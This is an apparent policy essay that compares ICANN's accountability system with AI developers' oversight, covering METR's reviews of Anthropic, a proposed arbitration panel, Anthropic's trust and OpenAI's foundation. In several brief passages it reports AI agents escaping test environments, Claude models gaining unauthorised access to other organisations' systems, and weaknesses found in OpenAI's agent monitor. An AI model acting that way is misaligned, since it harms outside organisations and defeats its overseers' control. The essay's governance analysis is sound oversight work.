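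The Commission has yet to show how it will use its powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

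California's SB 53, the law at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, is closer to the attorney general's power over ICANN because it lets the state enforce a company's own written commitments. A large developer that fails to follow its published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the attorney general can sue for it. The developer can still change the framework, including by removing a commitment, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

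CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer law. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). It can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could pursue a company that advertised a safeguard it did not have. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to call deceptive.

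Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, compares the three main proposals:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

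All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, which supervised ICANN until 2016, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Private lawsuits are another possibility. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop several companies from developing more advanced models, under California's law against unfair business practices (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026). OpenAI also has agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that grew out of their authority over its nonprofit parent.

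### Three meanings of "without state oversight"

The phrase can mean that no regulator supervises an organisation, that no law applies to the conduct in question, or that no court will enforce the organisation's contracts.

| Meaning | ICANN since 2016 | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | Partly true: no agency supervises its naming decisions, but California supervises it as a charity | Partly true in the US, false in the EU |
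| No relevant law | False | False |
| No court to enforce a contract | False | False, but outsiders rarely have a contract about safety |

ICANN's experience is useful mainly for showing what a private body does when no specialist agency reviews its ordinary decisions but general law still applies.

ICANN's record doesn't show how its mechanisms would work without relevant law. The Empowered Community's power to remove directors comes from California's corporate law, and the .org sale might well have gone through if no charity law had applied. ICANN is therefore not evidence that AI companies could regulate themselves if governments repealed their AI laws and shielded the companies from lawsuits.

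The third meaning matters most for anyone who wants to copy independent review. Under ICANN's bylaws, outsiders can bring a dispute to arbitration and a court can confirm the result. The courts that upheld the waiver of lawsuits did so because that arbitration existed. An AI developer based in the United States could already use the same courts without a new law from Congress. But neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework offers outsiders an arbitration agreement, so a court has no ruling to confirm.

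## Could an independent panel judge whether an AI developer kept its commitments?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already does work for Anthropic that resembles that of an ICANN review panel. In October and November 2026, it published three documents about the company, drawing on evidence that the public can't see. METR twice agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but doubted much of the reasoning behind that conclusion, and it had no power to make Anthropic address its doubts.

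### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covers the models the company had on 15 July. Its part on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, one of which is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

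The internal version also contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader of the public version would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

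### The November assessment

METR's next project was much larger. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

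Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and its benchmark analysis gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, as the evaluators disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR could at least tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

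Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. A company may have good reasons to narrow a voluntary research project, but if METR had been investigating a broken promise, the company being investigated would have removed one of the questions.

On the same day, METR published a shorter review of what Anthropic's August report had claimed about automated research. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close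 the company was to a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What Anthropic had to do in response

The published terms of these reviews did not require Anthropic to accept a finding, correct a report or delay a model. On 10 November, five days after the second and third documents appeared, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and expressly not on its observations of current ones. METR's work may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic did not concede METR's point about July.

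Criticism can still lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic report that had argued Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published a second review of the planned changes.

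Anthropic's policy requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, though the November announcement may bring more reports under that rule. The yearly check on procedural compliance is still the closest thing Anthropic has to an audit of its commitments.

The terms for outside evaluators improved during the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides what information belongs in those categories.

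Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given. METR is open about such problems. For example, it disclosed that a member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked the person's work.

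METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which suggests it isn't a captured reviewer. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Members of ICANN's standing panel have less to fear, since ICANN can remove them only for serious misconduct.

### Audits of risk and audits of promises

Other developers have also given METR access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production systems, but that METR has not verified this.

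These projects measure risk, not compliance. If a company broke a promise to test a model that happened to be harmless, METR would rightly find the risk low. A company could also keep every promise in a weak framework and still be dangerous.

Several proposals come closer to auditing promises. In a September 2026 pledge quoted by Gyges, Dario Amodei gives embedded evaluators the job of verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". Anthropic and other companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

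Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers that opt in. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with publication, which one company can do alone. A contract would later give an outsider the power to stop a decision, and a law would make the arrangement last. ICANN's independent review roughly resembles the contract step, but its panels have much less power to stop decisions.

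Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks such plans are premature. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is a serious objection to any panel that would rule on whether a model is safe, but a much weaker objection to one that rules on whether a company commissioned a review before releasing the model.

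### The text and the decisions

An ICANN panel compares ICANN's conduct with its articles and bylaws. An AI developer would have to specify just as precisely which document a panel should apply, and it may have more than one. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that the framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Amodei defended the framework and the looser policy as necessary for flexibility. If an arbitration clause covered only the weaker document, claimants could prove very few violations.

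The clause should also require the panel to apply the version of the commitment that was in force when the developer acted. Otherwise, a developer that expected to lose could amend the commitment while the case was pending.

With those additions, ICANN's approach works for firm promises about procedure. For conditional promises, such as a duty that begins when a model crosses a threshold, it needs another change so that the panel can decide whether the condition was met. It fails for a promise to keep risk acceptably low, because arbitrators who ruled on that would be making the developer's safety policy themselves.

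The range of decisions open to challenge would need less adaptation. ICANN's claimants can challenge actions or failures to act by its board, officers or staff, and a developer could copy that wording almost unchanged. It would have to make clear that training and internal use count as well as public release, because a panel that could review only public releases would miss a good deal. Brinsa considers the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the most useful dates in METR's November assessment, and for some models that internal release is the only one. METR (2026) thinks that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for misalignment than a review of one model when it goes public.

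### Who could bring a case?

ICANN's standing rule allows only people who have suffered a direct injury to bring a claim, which would exclude most of the people an AI developer's safety promises are meant to protect. If a developer skipped testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge, nobody could bring a claim until the model had caused harm, and by then the case would be too late to be much use.

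Even the looser test for standing in Namecheap's case required a concrete interest, such as that of someone who lives beside a planned dam. An AI developer's failure to keep its safety commitments could affect everyone in the world, so a panel that followed the same reasoning would have to let either everyone or no one bring a claim.

ICANN's bylaws contain a better model in the rule for the Empowered Community, which they treat as affected by everything ICANN does. A developer could give the same status to a short list of claimants, which might include:

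- its external reviewers;
- its own employees, who could file anonymously through a lawyer;
- a few public-interest organisations that an outside body selects for fixed terms.

The external reviewer would usually have the best evidence, but it should not be the only organisation on the list of those allowed to file cases. METR already worries about losing access, and it would worry much more if it had to file a case against the company whose offices it works in. An organisation like the Midas Project knows less but has no such access to lose. The list also limits the large number of requests that a popular AI company might otherwise receive. However, it gives considerable influence to whoever chooses the organisations, so the developer should not choose them.

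### Secret evidence

ICANN's panels can order disclosure and read disputed documents in private. A panel judging AI developers would need the same powers and would use them far more often.

A panel should be able to ask for whole categories of records, not only those that the developer already considers relevant. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its Claude models' work, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Nobody had hidden the fourth incident, and the company learned of it because it had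 to collect evidence for someone else.

ICANN's exceptions for competition-sensitive and legally privileged material don't help with a document that would be dangerous no matter who had it, such as the details of a biological test. The panel and a technical expert could read such material on the company's premises. Developers already share some secrets with outside reviewers. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk using evidence the company had not published.

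The claimant then can't answer the evidence, because it hasn't seen it. Some countries' courts deal with this in national security cases by appointing a special advocate, a lawyer with clearance who sees the secret material and argues for the excluded side. The advocate usually can't discuss the material with the client, but appointing one is better than leaving the developer's account unchallenged.

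### How closely should the panel look?

Under ICANN's rules, a panel makes its own findings of fact. This approach suits questions such as when a model went into use or whether a reviewer delivered a report. A developer should not win by showing that it sincerely believed it had complied.

Judgments about risk call for a standard between this and the deference that ICANN's panels show to reasonable business judgment. METR's practice is a useful guide. Among other things, METR considers whether a company has supplied adequate evidence for each major claim, separately from whether the conclusion is correct. It could therefore agree in May that the risk was very low and still find the report inadequate. A panel could likewise find a breach if a developer had promised a reasoned assessment and produced one that ignored the developer's own test results, without having to decide how dangerous the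 model was.

The panel would also need a rule for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. METR thought it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold, but a claimant who had to prove this would probably lose on that finding. The developer should bear the burden of proof because it has the evidence and chose the threshold. OpenAI already applies roughly this principle to itself in cybersecurity, where it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability because it could not rule that level out.

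### Pauses and publication

ICANN's test for interim relief would work badly in AI cases because it requires the balance of hardships to tip decidedly in the claimant's favour. The developer could prove exactly how much revenue a pause would cost, while the claimant could show only a small and disputed probability of catastrophic harm. An emergency panelist would have to estimate that risk in a few days, a task arbitrators are poorly suited to.

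A simpler rule would tie the pause to the commitment. If a developer promised to take one step before another, and the claimant shows that the first probably hasn't happened, the developer should halt the second until the panel rules. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 suggest that a developer can survive interrupting work on a model for a few weeks, though choosing to pause is much easier than obeying someone else's order.

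ICANN's practice of publishing decisions would be easier to copy. As at ICANN, the panel's findings and reasons should be public, but the panel, not the developer, should decide what to redact. It could adopt METR's practice of disclosing whether a conclusion depends on redacted evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company may keep the contents of records of its own decisions secret, but never the fact that the records exist. That limit is sensible and would also suit the panel's case files.

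### An invented case

Suppose a fictional developer called Larkspur has promised to get an outside review before deploying any model above its cybersecurity threshold. On 2 March 2026 it deploys such a model. The reviewer has been hired but hasn't started. An advocacy group on Larkspur's list of approved claimants files a case the same day.

Larkspur's two likely defences are that the model is below the threshold and that a release to selected customers isn't a deployment. Both are questions a panel can answer.

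If the request for a pause took 24 days, as Namecheap's did, an emergency panelist would rule on it on 26 March. At ICANN's pace, the full panel would be in place by late July. Even if the case moved as quickly as ICANN's fastest, the panel would not rule until February 2027. If Larkspur's board then took 22 months to reconsider, as ICANN's board did over .amazon, its new decision would come in December 2028.

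A 30-day timetable might look like this:

1. **Day 1:** The group files a claim of no more than five pages, and three members of a standing panel take the case.
2. **Day 3:** One of them decides whether the deployment must pause.
3. **Day 7:** Larkspur hands over its test results, its contract with the reviewer and its deployment records.
4. **Day 14:** A technical expert reports to the panel on whether the model is above the threshold.
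5. **Day 21:** Both sides argue the case by video.
6. **Day 30:** The panel publishes its ruling.

OpenAI's releases can stand in for Larkspur's later models. GPT-5.6 Sol was in use by July, and OpenAI judged Astra safe enough to release on 1 September. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in mid-November, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in the world in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026). The table shows how many of these four models would have come out before a ruling.

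| Timetable | Ruling | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 April 2026 | 0 of 4 |
| ICANN's six-month target | 2 September 2026 | 2 of 4 |
| ICANN's fastest case (11 months) | 2 February 2027 | 4 of 4 |
| Namecheap's first case (34 months) | 2 January 2029 | 4 of 4 |

The true numbers are probably higher. OpenAI's numbering suggests that versions 5.4 and 5.5 came out in the first half of the year, and one of them could have come out within the 30 days. By January 2029 there would also be two more years of releases. A late ruling would still settle what Larkspur's promise means for its next model, but it would do nothing about the model the group complained of.

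A 30-day deadline seems realistic. METR needed 11 weeks for its November assessment, but it was trying to measure how fast a whole company was improving. The test of OpenAI's monitoring took three weeks. Checking whether a review happened before a deployment should take a few days once the records arrive. Deciding whether the model is above the threshold is harder, but the burden of proof is on Larkspur. If it can't show by day 14 that its model is below the threshold, the panel can treat it as above and move on.

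The timetable also depends on having a standing panel in place before anyone files. ICANN took almost eight years after its reforms to name one. Larkspur would have to appoint its panel before the promise took effect, or it would have a reason to delay. 30 days is short only if the group learns of the deployment immediately. If Larkspur first used the model internally, outsiders might not hear about it for months, so its employees and embedded evaluators would need to be able to file.

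### A declaration, a new decision or a halt

Suppose that the panel rules against Larkspur on 1 April. If it can only declare a breach, Larkspur's customers keep the model and the company suffers mainly embarrassment. The ruling might still have legal consequences, because California's attorney general could use it as the starting point for seeking a penalty under the state's law on safety frameworks. But a state case would take time, and the attorney general need not bring one. Larkspur could meanwhile continue as before and drop the promise from its next framework. A declaration is easy to issue and can't do much damage if the panel is wrong, so it is a reasonable minimum.

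The panel could order Larkspur to obtain the review, consider it and publish a new decision by a fixed date. This respects the company's expertise, since the panel would not rule on whether the model should be on the market. ICANN's board changed its mind after it reconsidered .xxx and .amazon, but nobody had yet built anything on those domains. By April, Larkspur's customers would have put the model into their products, and the people deciding whether to withdraw it would be the ones who had released it without a review. They would probably find the review reassuring. An order to decide again is better suited to cases where the developer did an assessment badly and could redo it properly.

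A halt would stop the deployment until Larkspur had obtained the review, restoring the order it had promised in writing. For this particular promise, the panel would have to decide very little to order a halt, even though it sounds like the most intrusive remedy. The panel would not need to find that the model was dangerous. The halt would end when the reviewer delivered the report, whatever the report said, and Larkspur could then make its own decision about the model.

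A halt would partly harm people who had done nothing wrong. A hospital or security team that relied on the model might lose it overnight, which could itself be dangerous. The panel should be able to let existing users keep access for a short time, or to block only new ones. Larkspur would also lose business to rivals that had promised nothing, and if the expert had misjudged the threshold, the company could not recover the lost weeks. A right of appeal would help, but losing parties at ICANN have 60 days to appeal. If the halt were suspended during that period, Larkspur could wait for the review to finish.

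No ICANN panel has issued an order like this, and the panel in Namecheap's case concluded that it had no power to. Larkspur's framework would have to explicitly give the panel the power to halt a deployment, and specify which promises that power covers. Promises that one thing will happen before another are the best candidates, because everyone can tell when the halt should end.

Even a prompt halt works only if Larkspur still controls the model. The company can switch off access within minutes if it runs the model on its own computers. But if it has published the weights, people all over the world may have copies by the time anyone files a case, so only a remedy that takes effect before the release would work.

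## Who could remove an AI developer's directors?

If an AI developer's board ignored a panel's ruling, the last resort would be to replace the directors. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company can remove four of the seven. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation can remove all of them. At Google, Meta and SpaceX, founders have most of the votes.

The trust and the foundation are the nearest equivalents to ICANN's Empowered Community, since both exist to put something other than profit first. But each body's existing members choose its new members, and no outside group has a vote.

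### Anthropic's trust

Normally only shareholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. Anthropic thought this was too narrow for a company whose products might harm people who never dealt with it. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public has no contract with it and so no way to charge it for harm. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest, but that status doesn't let the public replace directors who fail to do so.

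In 2023 Anthropic created Class T, a kind of stock that only the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, that Class T generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The stock carries no right to profits and no vote on general shareholder business.

Under the original plan, the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It now elects four of seven, though one of those four seats needs an additional approval (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026, citing the final prospectus).

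Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of that vote through a single Class F share, so they can fill all three seats if they agree. The trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board between them. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

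If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes follow those of the public shareholders. The Class F share disappears once the entity that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so replacing it through elections will take longer. The trust's own share has no expiry date.

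The offering closed on 20 November, as Anthropic (2026) announced, so these rules now govern a public company.

### Choosing the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

The trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before they appoint a new trustee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from the rule. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to give a seat to its president, Daniela Amodei, so she can learn of a new trustee in advance. The notice requirement doesn't let the committee block an appointment, but when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the trust, Anthropic described the trustees as choosing new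 members in consultation with the company.

Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. That left three trustees out of five, according to The Information. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, but a trustee who hopes for a well-paid job there has a financial reason not to annoy its managers. There is no evidence that Cuéllar acted on that motive. A rule that trustees can't join the company for a few years after leaving the trust would remove the suspicion with little downside.

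The trust had four members in late October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

The fifth seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Shah is the only one left of the original trustees, who included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. None of the current four is known mainly for AI safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, and it matters because the trustees may have to decide whether the directors have mishandled a technical risk.

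### What the trust has done

Most of the trust's visible work has been appointing directors to Anthropic's board. It appointed Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, then Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee.

Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 gave the trust's appointees their first board majority, according to the company announcement that the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston quotes. They lost it when Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust had chosen only three of the six remaining directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

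For more than four months, the trust was entitled to a majority on the board but didn't have one. This may not have affected any decision, but the trust exists for emergencies, and its trustees can't predict when one will come.

The trust is not known to have removed any directors. It also has some powers short of removal. Anthropic must notify it before certain major steps, such as the handover of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the transfer of most of the company's shares, so that the trust can act through its directors. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust a say in external reviews and some Risk Reports, though the board can amend that policy without the trust's consent.

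The trustees also contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and the company plans to publish such a report every year. Outsiders can therefore see whom the trust appoints and what it publishes, but they can't easily tell what it has privately asked the company to do.

### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Critics suspected early on that the trust was weaker than it looked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. Anthropic had disclosed part of this in 2023, when it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. It called the trust an experiment that might need correcting, and planned to raise the required majorities as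 the trust gained power.

The size of the majority needed to override the trust has been hard to establish. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts it at 75% of voting power until November 2025, or alternatively majorities of the founders' and preferred shares, although the site's automated check rated the entry only partly correct. The threshold has reportedly been 85% since then. An increase would fit the 2023 plan, but the current rules may differ. loops found no way to override the trust without its consent in the charter as amended in September 2026, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Anthropic then adopted another charter for its listing.

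Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the critics were correct that others can overrule the trust, but that power now belongs mainly to insiders. Outside investors could hardly overrule the trust alone. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock, according to Zinner, but their shares have no general vote. All the other public and private shareholders together have 49.9% of the general vote, so they would need the founders' support to meet any threshold measured in general votes.

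The two filings answer several older complaints by disclosing how many directors the trust elects, how it picks trustees, how long they serve and who controls the remaining seats. On 22 October, four days before the first filing appeared, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article by Theo Francis, described an opaque trust with undisclosed rules and the power to block important decisions. The filing makes the trust look less powerful than the article suggested, because Class T has no general vote and, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes, the company gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy.

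The early critique's other complaint, which no filing could resolve, was that the real balance of power in an AI company may not match its documents. The critique gave OpenAI as an example.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business, which the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Foundation kept the power to appoint every director of the company and that its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions.

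OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept the change, because both states supervise the nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced the main conditions on 28 October 2025:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' profits.
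- The Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These terms are stronger than those of Anthropic's trust. The committee can stop a release directly, whereas the trust would generally have to work through its directors. The conditions also involve a public official who can complain if OpenAI drops them, much as California's attorney general did when ICANN was about to decide on the .org sale.

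The main weakness is that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so if the Foundation removed that board, most Foundation directors would be dismissing themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not be on the company's board, but two people can't outvote the rest. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Gioino that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had selected the current board himself. Fried also thought that if the terms made it harder to sell shares to the public, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax them.

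### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and gave little other explanation, though safety was reportedly one of its concerns. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Within five days the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats.

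OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. Employees reversed the decision, without a court ruling or shareholder vote, by threatening to take their knowledge to Microsoft, which was ready to hire them. ICANN's directors face a much weaker version of this threat, because staff who resigned in protest couldn't take the root zone with them.

The lack of an explanation probably made things worse, because employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a board that would not tell them what he had done. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, but not until 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

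ICANN's slow removal procedure has the advantage that the argument takes place in public before the final vote. If OpenAI's board had followed a similar procedure before dismissing Altman, it would have had to state its reasons and would have discovered how little support it had while it could still change course. But the procedure would also have given Altman's allies several weeks to organise against the board.

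Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people who can override a company's investors for the sake of its purpose. They know of only three companies that have installed such guardians: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors who chose their own successors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors ended the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there and in the territories Israel controls, which the directors had been trying to prevent.

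Fried thinks the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI damaged the mission they were protecting because nobody could restrain them. He prefers Anthropic's design because a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove its directors. He expects this "kill switch" to make the trustees back off if investors strongly object to their plans.

This is a good argument for the company's stability but a weaker one for public safety. A trust that backs off whenever investors strongly object can't help much if investors are pressing for a reckless release. Fried was also speaking in June, before the October filing. If the founders and employees now hold the power over the trust, the trustees have to worry less about outside investors and more about the people who build the models.

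That group would be hard to oppose even without special voting rights. Suppose the trust removed its four directors because they had allowed a dangerous release, and the replacements then dismissed the chief executive. The founders would still elect the other three directors, and the staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. The trust would need to persuade much of the staff before it acted.

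### How these bodies compare with ICANN's community

Some large developers have no mission guardian. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg holds most at Meta, and Elon Musk holds most at SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models. These shareholders can replace directors, and nobody else can without their consent.

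The table leaves these companies out and compares the two guardians with the Empowered Community.

| | Empowered Community | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members? | Five constituencies, each by its own rules | The existing trustees | The Foundation's existing directors |
| What starts a removal? | A petition within a constituency | A decision by the trustees | A decision by the Foundation's board |
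| Are the reasons public? | Yes, there is a public forum | No known duty to publish them | No known duty to publish them |
| Who can override it? | Nobody, if the removal followed the rules | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | No known shareholder override, but two attorneys general can enforce the 2025 terms |
| How has it used its power? | No removals | Several appointments, no known removals | No known removals since 2025, but the earlier board dismissed Altman and took him back |

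The trust and the foundation could act much faster than ICANN's community. Five trustees can meet in an afternoon, while a removal at ICANN takes weeks. The trustees can also discuss secret evidence, which ICANN's community can't do in a public forum. But if the trust and the foundation do nothing, outsiders have no way to start the process. At ICANN, an internet user who wants a director removed can at least petition a constituency and receive an answer.

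### Who would an AI developer's community be?

A developer that wanted something closer to ICANN's system would first have to decide who gets a vote. ICANN could build on groups that already dealt with it, such as the regional address registries, whose membership is fairly clear. An AI developer affects almost everyone, and most of those people have never formed groups to deal with it.

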